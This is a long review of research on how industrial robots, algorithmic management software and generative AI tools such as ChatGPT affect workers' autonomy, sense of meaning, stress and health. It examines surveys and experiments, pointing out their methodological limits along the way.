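Even if R counts new robots rather than the total, and food companies installed all 555 extra robots per 10,000 workers within four years, the equation implies a loss of only about 3 percent. They actually added 20 per 10,000 between 2016 and 2020. Straight-line multiplication also gives a strange answer for mining, which went from less than half a robot per 10,000 workers to 11. That rise of 2,600 percent would have reduced miners' sense of meaning by 23 percent.

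The percentages are arbitrary because the researchers chose 50 as the average score. If they had chosen 100 and kept the same spread, every percentage would halve. Standard deviations are a better guide, and by that measure the average effect is small. Workers who feared losing their job within six months scored 2.6 points lower on meaningfulness, more than twice the loss from raising robot use in food factories to the level in car plants.

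### Who loses autonomy

The average loss is small, but it differs widely between workers. Among people whose jobs involve repetitive hand or arm movements, each unit on the robot scale, which is nearly a threefold increase, lowered autonomy by 0.85 points. Among everyone else the loss was 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. People who didn't work with computers lost 1.3 points, while those who did lost nothing. Dealing with customers, patients or other outsiders seemed to halve the loss, though the evidence is weaker. Workers without a degree also lost more than graduates.

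Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the computer users as people who probably control, program or oversee the robots. If so, they resemble Blauner's refinery operators, whose alienation he expected to fall as automation advanced. But the survey asked only whether the job involved computers, so many of these workers may be in accounts or sales and have no contact with robots.

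None of these advantages protected the meaning of work. Computer users lost as much of it as others, and people who dealt with outsiders lost about twice as much as those who didn't. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people find meaning in the goals they pursue, not in the content of their tasks. That would explain why better tasks don't help, but not why robots make work less meaningful. If the estimate were picking up old differences between industries instead of an effect of robots, one would also see roughly this pattern, a loss that hardly depends on people's tasks.

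The effect on autonomy nearly vanished over time. In the 2010 survey each unit of robots reduced autonomy by 0.9 points, and in 2021 by about 0.1. Workers may have learned to use the machines to their advantage. But the surveys may not be comparable, because the 2021 survey took place by telephone during the pandemic and 54 percent of its respondents were graduates, compared with about 30 percent before.

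### Safer and faster work

Robots take over some of the work that injures people. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues used the earlier mix of industries in each local labour market in the United States to estimate how many robots it had gained. Their instrument was robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries. Unlike Nikolova and her co-authors, they compared each area with itself over time, so permanent differences between areas do not affect the estimates. They also checked that injuries had not already been falling faster in the late 1990s in the areas that gained the most robots after 2005.

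An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, from an average of 7.1. Injuries bad enough to keep someone off work showed no clear change. The actual increase between 2005 and 2011 was only about a quarter that size, so it prevented roughly one injury a year for every 300 workers.

Work also became more intense. Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2022), in *Does robotization affect job quality?*, studied industrial workers in 80 European regions between 1995 and 2005. Their index of intensity covers speed, deadlines and time pressure, and whether machines, targets or bosses set the pace. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised it by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, or 60 to 80 percent of a standard deviation. The effects in the meaningfulness study were far smaller, but the two aren't comparable because the standard deviation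 here is for regional averages, which vary less than individuals do. They used South Korean industries as their instrument, and the result held when they used Sweden, or Australia and Switzerland, instead. As a check, they tested for an effect on farm and service workers in the same regions, who rarely share a workplace with robots, and found none.

Antón and colleagues found no effect on skills and discretion, which seems to contradict the loss of autonomy. Their index combines control over tasks with training and complex work, so gains in training or complexity may have hidden a loss of control. They also had only about 30 workers per region in each survey, too few to detect a small effect. Still, they measured changes within regions, which avoids the main weakness of the meaningfulness study, so their result gives reason to doubt that robots reduced autonomy much on average. Under Karasek's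 model, strain would still increase if demands rose while control stayed the same.

### Mental health

Americans in areas with more robots reported worse mental health. The increase in robots that prevented 1.2 injuries per 100 workers also added about half a day a month of poor mental health, to an average of 3.7 days, and raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by about 10 percent. Gihleb and colleagues found no clear effect on suicide. The mental health figures cover all adults in an area, including those out of work, while the injury figures cover only workers. Robots may therefore have made the remaining jobs safer while harming people who lost theirs or expected to.

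The German evidence partly supports this explanation. The same team followed 6,228 German workers and found that those more exposed to robots were slightly less likely to have a disability or a physically heavy job. Their satisfaction with work and life didn't change significantly. The team thinks the main reason for the difference is that robots had not caused disruptive job losses in Germany.

But *Are they coming for us?* (Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner, 2024) used the same German panel and found that mental health got worse as robots spread through 14 manufacturing sectors between 2002 and 2018. Measurement explains part of the disagreement, because Gihleb's team gave each occupation a fixed score for psychological burden, which would miss a welder who stayed a welder but felt worse. It can't explain all of it, because the team also asked people directly how satisfied they were.

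Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner traced most of the harm to two causes: worry about job security and a weaker sense of achievement. The second surprised them, since robots could have raised people's sense of achievement by taking over monotonous tasks. According to WU Vienna's *Humans vs. machines?* (2024), they suggest that workers felt less connection between their own work and the finished product. The finding on achievement is the closest that research on robots comes to measuring self-worth, and it fits Danaher and Nyholm's argument that machines can produce good results that count as nobody's achievement. The evidence for the two causes is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because people whose mental health is already poor tend to worry more and think less of their achievements. The harm was greatest among workers close to retirement and those in low-skilled or routine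 jobs.

### The same robot, different jobs

Industry figures don't show what happened inside individual workplaces. A 2012 study by Barrett and colleagues, retold by Nikolova and colleagues, describes a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, so their work became more interesting. The assistants had known where every medicine belonged. Now they loaded packets into a machine that put each one in its place, and they lost both their expertise and their say over the work. The technicians gained status because the robot often stalled and only they had permission to fix it, even when an assistant knew how.

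The robot improved two jobs and made the assistants' job worse, partly because nobody needed to remember where things were shelved any more. But management made the rule about repairs, and could have trained and authorised the assistants to do them.

Warehouse managers also had some choice in how robots changed jobs. *The role of robotization in work design* (Berkers, Rispens and Le Blanc, 2023) compared the jobs of order pickers and packers in eight warehouses that had brought in robots. All eight automated whatever the technology could do efficiently, and some ended up with jobs made of "left-over tasks". Only two involved employees in the change and treated the quality of their work as important. Some of the others improved jobs by luck, making them less tiring or giving people a chance to learn new skills. Where managers paid no attention to the quality of work, employees risked simpler,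 faster jobs with less autonomy. Eight warehouses are too few to show how common each outcome is.

Warehouse pickers may be able to make more of their own decisions with little loss of output. In *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy*, which did not concern robots, 18 pickers worked under a system that left more decisions to them. Their well-being improved and their output held steady, and a laboratory experiment gave similar results. However, the pickers were volunteers, and a group of 18 is too small to rule out a moderate loss of output. How many decisions to leave to workers also matters for the software that increasingly sets the pace of warehouse work, with or without robots.

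### From robot arms to AI

Antón and colleagues write that the uses of industrial robots have little in common with those of AI. The robots they studied mostly stay in one place and repeat a narrow physical task. AI writes, programs and makes decisions, so it affects people whose work robots could not do. Brookings also says it is unclear whether the findings will hold for generative AI, which will probably affect highly skilled workers.

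This matters most for the finding about computers. Office workers probably kept their autonomy because industrial robots could not do any of their work, but AI works on the same computers they use. An insurance clerk would have been among the protected workers in the robot studies, but she is now among the most exposed. Her position would be like the pharmacy assistant's if AI took over her decisions, and closer to the pharmacist's if it took over only her paperwork.

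The health findings on robots probably apply unevenly to AI. The clearest benefit of robots was fewer injuries, but office work such as claims processing causes few injuries. Worry about being replaced could carry over more easily, because it depends on what people expect as well as on what the machine can do. Nikolova and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which about 40 percent of workers feared that smart machines would take over their tasks, and this fear lowered their job satisfaction.

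AI will also be harder to study this way. The robot studies work because some industries bought hundreds of robots per 10,000 workers while others bought almost none. When most industries start using AI within a few years of one another, there is no slow group to compare them with, and adoption abroad does little to explain why a particular firm adopted it. AI systems are also difficult to count in a useful way, since one system can handle a single clerk's letters or every claim a company receives. The robot federation assumes that a robot stays in service for 12 years, long enough for managers to notice that a job has become worse and redesign it. An AI system can take over different tasks after one update, so the tasks left to a clerk may change before anyone has worked out how to turn them into a decent job.

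## Workplaces where software directs and rates people

While robots take over some of a worker's tasks, software can take over the supervisor's, including drawing up the roster, handing out work, setting the pace and judging the result. This is called algorithmic management. It spread from ride-hailing and delivery apps to ordinary workplaces, and it doesn't have to involve AI. The employer still sets the goal, as under Taylor's written instructions, but the software applies it to each worker all day.

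### One shift at a call centre

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the European Commission asked 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries about eight functions that software might perform at their workplace. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this telephone survey, called AIM-WORK.

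An agent on an insurer's claims line gets next week's roster from an app, which bases it on a forecast of calls. On Monday the system connects her to a caller as soon as she logs in. A panel on her screen lists the questions to ask, in order, and a clock beside it turns red after six minutes. This call takes fourteen minutes, because the caller has just come out of hospital and keeps forgetting what he was saying.

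After a call-centre agent finishes a call, the customer receives a text asking him to score her out of five. The software sends more of the calls that earn commission to agents with high scores. By lunchtime, a screen on the wall ranks her 31st out of 40, and she has missed out on the points agents earn for keeping their calls short all morning. If her score stays low for a month, the software will cancel her Saturday shifts.

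A supervisor could do all of this, and Theo already had scripts, a fixed schedule and targets for the length of his calls. But a supervisor who overheard the fourteen-minute call might let it pass. The software counts fourteen minutes unless its designers gave her a place to record the reason. A supervisor may have favourites, though, whereas the software times every agent the same way.

Few workers face all eight functions.

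| What the software does | All EU workers | Call-centre workers |
|---|---|---|
| Sets rosters or shifts | 24% | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% | 35% |
| Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% | 10% |
| Sets the pace | 5% | 15% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% | 32% |
| Awards points or prizes | 13% | 16% |
| Uses customer ratings to allocate work | 4% | 16% |
| Can cancel shifts over low scores | 7% | 7% |

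The call-centre column rests on only 69 people, so some of its figures could easily be ten points out.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues sort the software's functions into two groups. Direction covers rosters, tasks, instructions and pace, while evaluation covers rankings, points, customer ratings and cancelled shifts. Call-centre agents get a lot of evaluation. Direction is most common in transport and storage. A warehouse picker, for example, gets mostly direction, through a scanner that shows the next shelf and counts down the seconds to reach it.

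Estimates of how common these practices are depend heavily on how the question is asked. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the 2024 round of the European Working Conditions Survey, in which 19 percent of employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18 percent that it allocated their tasks and 10 percent that it determined their hours. The figure for tasks is close to AIM-WORK's, but the figure for hours is less than half of AIM-WORK's. AIM-WORK asked whether a digital device allocated people's shifts automatically, and some people may have said yes because they receive their roster by phone, even though a manager wrote it.

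Employers give much higher figures. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms. About 79 percent of the firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used some form of algorithmic management, compared with 90 percent in the United States and 40 percent in Japan. A firm counted if it used any of 15 kinds of tool, some of which only collect information about staff. Managers often said that the tools improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying.

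### Which functions go with worse jobs

Taken separately, direction and evaluation had almost no relation to working conditions in AIM-WORK. Each had a correlation of −0.04 with autonomy and no more than 0.03 with stress.

Differences are clearer among workers who face several practices at once. For about 2 percent of EU workers, software tracks their location and computer activity and also directs and rates them, which Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues call full platformisation. After adjustment for country, sector, occupation, pay and other characteristics, these workers scored 0.30 standard deviations lower on autonomy and 0.18 higher on stress than workers who use digital tools but face little or none of this management. The average worker in this group has less autonomy than about 62 percent of the comparison group.

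Another 7 percent, mostly in manual jobs, have software that tracks their location and directs them. Their autonomy was 0.11 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, and their stress was 0.08 higher. A further 9 percent, mostly in offices, have software that monitors their computer use and rates them. They had less flexible hours than the comparison group, but their autonomy and stress did not clearly differ.

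In *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe*, Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the same survey one practice at a time. Software that regulates how or how fast people carry out a task was most strongly linked to lost discretion and harder work. Braverman's theory would predict this, because such software takes the planning of the work away from the people doing it, whereas a roster fixes their hours but leaves the method to them. Workers who faced more algorithmic management practices also tended to be worse off.

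Of the three software functions Eurofound studied (performance monitoring, automatic task allocation and automatic scheduling), monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. Among people whose jobs demanded more than they could cope with given their support, skills and freedom, those monitored by software were more exhausted and less engaged, and had more conflict between work and family. Monitoring and strain together were associated with somewhat worse outcomes than the two would predict separately. Automatic task allocation neither eased nor worsened the effects of a strained job, and automatic scheduling may have eased them slightly.

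The two surveys probably disagree less than they appear to. Eurofound did not count software that sets the pace or gives instructions as a separate function, so its results for monitoring may include some of the harm from those practices. Employees under algorithmic management were also more likely to say that targets and machines determined how fast they worked. A call-centre agent who knows she is rated on speed will hurry without being told to. Eurofound's result for task allocation makes sense because an agent who is assigned a caller can still handle the call in her own way.

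Workers can also have low autonomy without software. The 6 percent of EU workers who used no digital tools scored 0.17 standard deviations below the comparison group on autonomy, though they reported less stress. In Karasek's terms, many of them may have passive jobs, while the workers with the most software are closer to having high-strain jobs.

### Why one round of interviews cannot show the cause

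AIM-WORK and the European Working Conditions Survey interviewed each person once, so they show which jobs had the software and what those jobs were like at the time, but not what they were like before the software was introduced.

Suppose a country has 100 warehouse jobs that score 40 for autonomy and 100 office jobs that score 60, and that software has no effect on either score. If employers install it in 40 of the warehouse jobs and 10 of the office jobs, workers with the software will average 44 and workers without it will average 52. The eight-point gap exists only because employers installed the software mostly in warehouse jobs.

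Researchers can remove that kind of gap by comparing warehouse workers only with other warehouse workers. In AIM-WORK, fully platformised workers earned about half a standard deviation less than the comparison group, but the difference vanished after adjustment for occupation, country and the other controls. They also had less autonomy, and that difference hardly changed after adjustment, so it is harder to explain by the kinds of jobs they do.

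But researchers can adjust only for what they asked about. The survey has no measure of how strict employers are, for example, and a strict warehouse owner may both install the software and refuse people breaks. All the characteristics together, including the software, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in autonomy. The answers may also be biased, because people under strain may notice monitoring more, as may have happened in Sprigg's call centres. The people who hated the system most may have quit before the interviewers rang, which would bias the results in the other direction.

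To separate these explanations, researchers would need to question the same workers before and after an employer installs a system, as well as workers at a similar site without one.

### Why the harm may depend on the country

Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that platformisation was linked to lower autonomy and harder work almost only in Central and Eastern EU member states. In Western member states, job quality was generally neither better nor worse. The researchers argue that labour market institutions, such as collective bargaining and employment law, are key to preventing the harm.

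Evidence from Germany gives this argument some support. Software that tracks and directs manual workers tends to be common in countries with a lot of manufacturing, but it is fairly rare in Germany. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues point to case studies in which German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees to management, restricted monitoring and algorithmic management.

But employers also use the software differently from one country to the next. It allocates tasks to 40 percent of workers in Poland and 35 percent in Finland, but it sets the pace for 12 percent in Poland and 2 percent in Finland, and gives instructions to 18 percent in Poland and 4 percent in Finland. Setting the pace and giving instructions are the two functions with the strongest links to harm. In many Central and Eastern states, between 5 and 10 percent of workers are fully platformised, several times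 the EU average. Workers there may therefore fare worse because they are more exposed to the software, not because the same exposure does them more harm. Institutions could still explain the difference if they stop employers from using the most controlling functions.

Algorithmic management was slightly more common in workplaces with a union, after adjustment for sector, country and firm size, so unions don't seem to prevent employers from adopting it. If unions help workers, they probably do so by influencing how employers use it.

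For *Computer in command*, a study for the think tank Foundation for European Progressive Studies, Jensen and Nørgaard (2024) surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76 percent experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs. Swedish warehouse workers who faced more algorithmic management had less autonomy and less trust in their employer.

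This is a problem for a simple contrast between East and West, because Nordic unions are strong. The neutral national averages may hide harm in a few sectors, because they mix warehouse workers with many people whose software only sends them a roster.

Jensen and Nørgaard also found that the harm was much smaller where employees had a lot of influence and managers were open about their decisions. In those workplaces, employers could use algorithmic management without lower job satisfaction, autonomy or trust. Nørgaard adds that even under those conditions, people can take only so much surveillance. Not all workplaces meet the conditions. In Finland, only a minority of employees were happy with what their employer told them, and only a minority thought they had a say in how it used algorithms.

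The result fits self-determination theory, but it comes from comparing workplaces. Managers who explain their decisions and listen to staff are probably better managers in other ways, so their employees might be happier with any system. The survey also covered only union members.

Even managers who want to be open about how the software rates people may find it hard, because a supervisor who can't work out why the system ranked an agent 31st can hardly explain the ranking to her. Managers surveyed by Milanez and colleagues complained that they could not easily follow the tools' logic and that it was unclear who was accountable for the results.

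### Skilled freelancers under close control

Freelancers who work remotely through online platforms usually have no works council. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports on a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, with almost 4,000 responses in 15 EU countries. The platforms logged the working time of 78 percent of respondents, monitored the messages of 67 percent, and recorded the screens or keystrokes of 53 percent.

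About 43 percent worked under what Eurofound calls comprehensive control, which combines heavy surveillance, rankings and points, little choice of tasks, and penalties for poor scores. Only 14 percent had low control on all of these measures. Between 20 and 27 percent, depending on the group, said their platform would immediately suspend or remove them for falling below a threshold.

On the platforms, skilled workers are the most closely controlled, even though simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to measure. More than half of software developers, technology consultants and people providing AI services worked under comprehensive control, and no more than a tenth of any of these groups had low control. Eurofound suggests that platforms do this by breaking professional projects into small tasks, which is roughly what Taylor did with manual trades. In the robot studies, graduates lost less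 autonomy than other workers, but their skills may protect them less from software that can count what they produce on a screen.

Workers aged 50 to 65 faced less control of every kind. Eurofound thinks they may choose less controlling platforms, helped by their established reputations. Some other workers may also have chosen to accept surveillance in return for better-paid projects. The figures measure how closely platforms control workers but not how workers feel about it.

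### Whether people would rather have a person or a program watch them

Surveys compare workers who have the software with workers who don't. Two teams of psychologists ran experiments on the narrower question of whether people mind being monitored by a program more than by a person, and reached opposite conclusions.

Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four studies with 1,195 people for *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In the first, 107 Americans recalled a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomous under AI and having a stronger desire to criticise, avoid or game the monitoring.

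The next two studies put students in an online meeting and asked them to invent ideas for a theme park. Some believed an AI was watching them, although it was only an account the researchers had created. Others had a research assistant watching. After three minutes, both groups received a message that they were not coming up with enough ideas. Working alone afterwards, the students who believed an AI had monitored them produced 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant. About 31 percent of the first group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 percent of the second.

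In that version, the assistant spoke to the students and then left, while the AI account stayed and sent a written message, so the difference in results could have come from the delivery. Schlund and Zitek removed those differences in delivery in the third study, and students under the AI still produced fewer ideas, 6.2 against 7.7. They also felt less autonomous, scoring 3.9 on a seven-point scale against 4.6. But the loss of autonomy did not account for the lower number of ideas, which may have had another cause, such as unease or distraction.

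Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 people and found that they preferred being tracked by software to being tracked by a person. In the first, students had to choose which of two apps would track them during a test. Both apps gave the same kind of feedback, but an algorithm ran one and a human analyst ran the other. About 79 percent chose the algorithm.

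In the second experiment, 215 business students rated two job offers that differed only in who analysed the data from a badge recording their social interactions at work. They rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.5 out of 7 when an algorithm analysed the data and 2.7 when a person did. They expected to feel freer under the algorithm because they would worry less about other people's judgement. In contrast, Schlund and Zitek's participants felt less free when monitored by a program than by a person.

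Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the monitoring explains the difference, in line with Deci and Ryan's distinction between informative and controlling judgement. People can ignore a program's bad advice, but a wrong evaluation counts against them. In Schlund and Zitek's fourth study, 814 people imagined selling by telephone while an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls, either to evaluate them or to help them develop. Raveendhran and Fast had already varied the purpose of monitoring in their third experiment, in which 1,101 employed Americans imagined wearing a badge at work.

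| | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|
| **Schlund and Zitek: felt autonomy (1 to 7)** | | |
| To help the worker develop | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| To evaluate the worker | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| **Raveendhran and Fast: willingness to accept tracking (1 to 7)** | | |
| To help the worker develop | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| For the company's decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |

In Schlund and Zitek's study, telling people that monitoring would help them develop, rather than evaluate them, raised their felt autonomy by 0.69 points when an algorithm did the monitoring and by 0.18 points when a person did. People felt less autonomy when an algorithm evaluated them than when a person did. When the purpose was development, they felt slightly more autonomy with the algorithm, but that difference could be chance. The same pattern appeared more weakly in people's intention to quit.

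Purpose explains only part of the disagreement. Raveendhran and Fast's participants still preferred the program to a person when the company was going to use the data to make decisions about staff, whereas they should have preferred a person if purpose explained all of it. They preferred the program by 0.32 points in that case and by 0.47 otherwise, a difference small enough to be chance.

The role of the program differed too. In Raveendhran and Fast's badge experiments, the algorithm analysed the data and the company made the decisions. In Schlund and Zitek's, people expected the algorithm itself to judge their work, or had just received negative feedback from it. The studies also monitored different things. A badge records whom someone talks to, which she may not want a colleague in human resources to look through, while it is fairly normal for a supervisor to listen to sales calls. Raveendhran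 and Fast suggest that people who accept tracking by technology may dislike it when the technology makes decisions about staff on its own.

Their last experiment fits this reading less well, because it concerned an airline call centre and people still preferred the program, even for job-related tracking. But the tracker was an optional smartwatch that the company offered as a way to earn a bigger bonus.

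People may mind being judged by a program so much because it misses context. Schlund and Zitek argue that people expect a human to understand their reasons, and overestimate how well humans do, but expect a program to take everything literally, so they feel they must behave in ways it can't misread. One student complained that people were "just trying to think of ideas and the AI monitor went off". The experiments did not measure these beliefs directly. van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, make a similar argument about people who do small tasks online, whom they surveyed in three waves. They think the loss of context is a key reason why workers comply with surveillance, work around it or resist it.

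The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that people dislike having a person look at everything they do, and also dislike having a program decide what it means. The agent with the fourteen-minute call might be glad that no colleague heard her fumbling, but still want somebody to know about the hospital before the call counts against her. Many real systems combine both problems, because the software scores every call and her supervisor sees the scores.

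Whether people are monitored at all also matters more than whether a person or a program does it. In Raveendhran and Fast's fourth experiment, 82 percent of people who imagined a job without tracking liked their situation, compared with 47 percent of those who imagined being tracked by an algorithm and about 41 percent of those who imagined being tracked by a person. Nearly all of this evidence comes from imagined jobs or sessions of a few minutes, with no wages at stake, and both teams ran their experiments before ChatGPT existed. After a year, people may stop noticing who or what is tracking them, or they may become more resentful as mistaken judgments accumulate.

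To give feedback without causing resentment, employers could show workers their own figures but not use them to decide pay or discipline. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an employer promises this and then uses the figures to evaluate people. If employers do use the figures this way, someone could hear the worker's explanation before they decide. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a right to have a person review automated decisions that affect their accounts, pay or working conditions. Such a review would help the claims agent only if the reviewer had time to listen to the call and was free to overrule the score.

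## Experiments in which people work with generative AI

In Schlund and Zitek's study, students did the work and a program judged it. When people use generative AI, the AI usually writes and the person decides whether the text is good enough. In some experiments, people had nothing to do but paste in the AI's answer, while in others they still came up with the ideas, made the plan or did the whole task. Together, the results give some idea of which parts of the work people mind losing.

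### Free use of ChatGPT in early 2023

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each did two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email, and each task took 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for a document editor, so that both groups had the same extra step.

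People with ChatGPT took 17 minutes over the second task, compared with 27 for the others. Professionals from the same occupations, who didn't know who had used AI, gave the ChatGPT group higher grades. The group did this mostly by having ChatGPT do the writing, although nobody had told them to work this way. After pasting in a large block of text, people worked on it for only about three minutes on average, and their submissions earned no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output.

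Participants who used the AI also enjoyed the task more, by about half a standard deviation, or a little over one point on the ten-point scale. They felt slightly more skilled and effective, though that difference could be due to chance. Two weeks later, the two groups were equally satisfied with their jobs. In a later version of the paper, with 453 participants, Noy and Zhang found no difference after two months either.

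The two questions measured different things, so the results don't show that the pleasure wore off. People first rated how much they had enjoyed one task, and later how satisfied they were with their whole job, which half an hour of writing was unlikely to change. The follow-up was also unlikely to detect a lasting benefit from using ChatGPT, because by then 34 percent of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, but so had 18 percent of the other group. Even if using ChatGPT raised job satisfaction by half a standard deviation, the gap between the groups would be only 0.16 × 0.5, or 0.08 standard deviations, and a survey of about 400 people can't reliably detect a gap much smaller than 0.3.

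Participants had other reasons to enjoy the task that an ordinary job would not provide. About two-thirds of the ChatGPT group had never used it before, and many wrote that they had enjoyed discovering it. Most participants also earned a fixed $10 plus a bonus for quality, so they could keep the ten minutes they saved, whereas an employee who finishes early is usually given more work.

### Copying the answer

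Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment by Yidan Yin, Elena Hayoung Lee and two colleagues. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did writing tasks that resembled their daily work. The researchers assigned each person to write the first text unaided, to use AI to work on their own ideas, or to generate an answer with AI and paste it in, as most of Noy and Zhang's participants had chosen to do. Everyone then wrote a second text without AI.

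After the first text, people who had pasted in an AI answer scored nearly 20 percent lower on psychological ownership, the feeling that the result was theirs, than people who had written unaided. They scored nearly 10 percent lower on confidence that they could do such a task without AI, and on how meaningful the work seemed. People who had used AI to develop their own ideas scored about the same on all three measures as those who had written unaided. Yet the people who pasted enjoyed the task more and were happier with the result, by up to 29 percent.

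In both experiments, people enjoyed handing over a writing task, but the results on confidence seem to conflict, probably largely because the questions were different. Noy and Zhang asked people how skilled they had felt during the task, when many had access to ChatGPT. Yin and her colleagues asked how well people thought they could manage without it. Both results could hold, since people can feel very capable with the tool and still doubt their ability to work without it.

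Whether people choose how they use AI may also matter. Noy and Zhang's participants chose to paste, whereas Yin's were instructed to. According to self-determination theory, that instruction alone could make the work feel less like their own. An employer that requires staff to put every letter through AI comes close to Yin's pasting condition, while one that only offers the tool is closer to Noy and Zhang's experiment.

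The losses were moderate. For example, if people who wrote unaided rated the meaning of their work at 5 on a seven-point scale, a 10 percent loss would lower the rating to 4.5. With only about 90 people in each condition, a loss of 0.3 standard deviations could easily have gone unnoticed, so the results don't establish that using AI on your own ideas does no harm.

Two other sources report similar results but add little evidence. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 people and found that AI reduced both meaning and ownership, though less among those satisfied with their jobs. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports on 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the United States, six in ten of whom said AI had done most of the thinking. Volunteers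 reported less confidence in their own reasoning and less ownership of their ideas, but those who challenged the output or added their own research felt more confident. This is a correlation, and people who are already confident are probably more willing to challenge the output.

### Approving a story or directing it

People can divide a task with AI in several ways that fall between pasting its answer and developing their own ideas. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) compared three of these ways with 285 students. On the first day, all the students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second, they wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, each under one of three randomly assigned sets of rules.

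| Rules | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing | Similarity of the group's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no AI | Student | Student | 0.65 |
| Approve only | AI | AI | 0.78 |
| Student plans | Student | AI | 0.71 |
| Working together | Student and AI | Student and AI | 0.74 |

The last column scores how close each story was in meaning to the rest of its group, with 1 being the closest possible match. Students in the approve-only group could accept or reject what ChatGPT produced but were told not to offer their own ideas. Those who planned their stories also had to leave the drafting to the AI, so the two groups differed mainly in who decided what the story was about and how it went.

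The students reported that the second story took 36 percent less time than the first, with no significant difference between the three sets of rules. Some of that saving may come from practice, since everyone did the story without AI first. Restricting people to approving drafts would apparently save an employer no extra time and might reduce quality. Readers' ratings of the stories changed less favourably in the approve-only group than in the group that worked with the AI throughout, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The gap between the approve-only group and the students who planned their own stories was 0.27 points and not quite statistically significant.

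Students in the approve-only group rated how much flexibility the process gave them to achieve what they wanted at 5.10 out of 7 on the first day and 4.31 on the second. Ratings in the other two groups showed no comparable fall. But when Hosanagar and Ahn compared the change in the approve-only group directly with the changes in the other two, the differences could have been due to chance. Because students were randomly assigned to groups, this comparison is a stronger test than the fall within one group, so the results are not clear evidence that approving feels more confining than directing.

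The evidence on pride is slightly better. A language model searched 270 of the students' short essays about the experience for ten themes, and a person checked a fifth of its work. Approve-only students expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI than the other two groups combined. The probability that chance alone would produce such a large gap was 0.0025 for partnership and 0.0052 for pride. Because one or two of ten themes may differ by luck, the usual correction multiplies each probability by ten. This gives 0.025 for partnership, below the conventional limit of 0.05, and 0.052 for pride, just above it. The groups did not clearly differ in explicit complaints about losing authorship or their own voice, although one might have expected the largest difference there.

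In the essays, one student in the approve-only group reported feeling "super removed from the content of the story", and others complained that the AI's story was flat or strayed from what they had in mind. A student who had planned the story said the AI's draft stayed true to their idea but "just didn't have my voice". Students also praised working together with the AI as a real partnership.

Students who had written the best stories on their own did worse under approve-only rules than strong writers in the other groups. Their skill had less chance to affect the result, similar to how quick builders in Ariely's Lego experiment lost most of their advantage. For a good writer, the time saved probably doesn't make up for that loss.

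Braverman's distinction between planning and carrying out work applies to these groups, though not in the way he expected. The students who wrote their own outlines reversed Taylor's system, since they planned the work and a machine carried it out, and they seem not to have minded much. In the approve-only group, the AI did both and the students inspected the result.

### The next task, done alone

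Few people use AI for everything they do, so it also matters how they feel when they go back to working unaided. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and their colleagues ran four experiments on this with more than 3,500 people. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review of a subordinate (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some people used ChatGPT for their first task but not their second, and others did both unaided.

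The researchers summarise their results in an article for managers, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *Research*. AI improved the work, making reviews longer and more analytical and emails warmer. But when people moved to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation dropped by 11 percent on average and their boredom rose by 20 percent. Both measures stayed fairly steady among people who had worked without AI throughout.

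The larger percentage change in boredom does not necessarily mean a larger effect, because the same change in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. People usually report less boredom than motivation in experiments like these. If boredom began at 2.5 on a seven-point scale and motivation at 5, both would have moved by about half a point.

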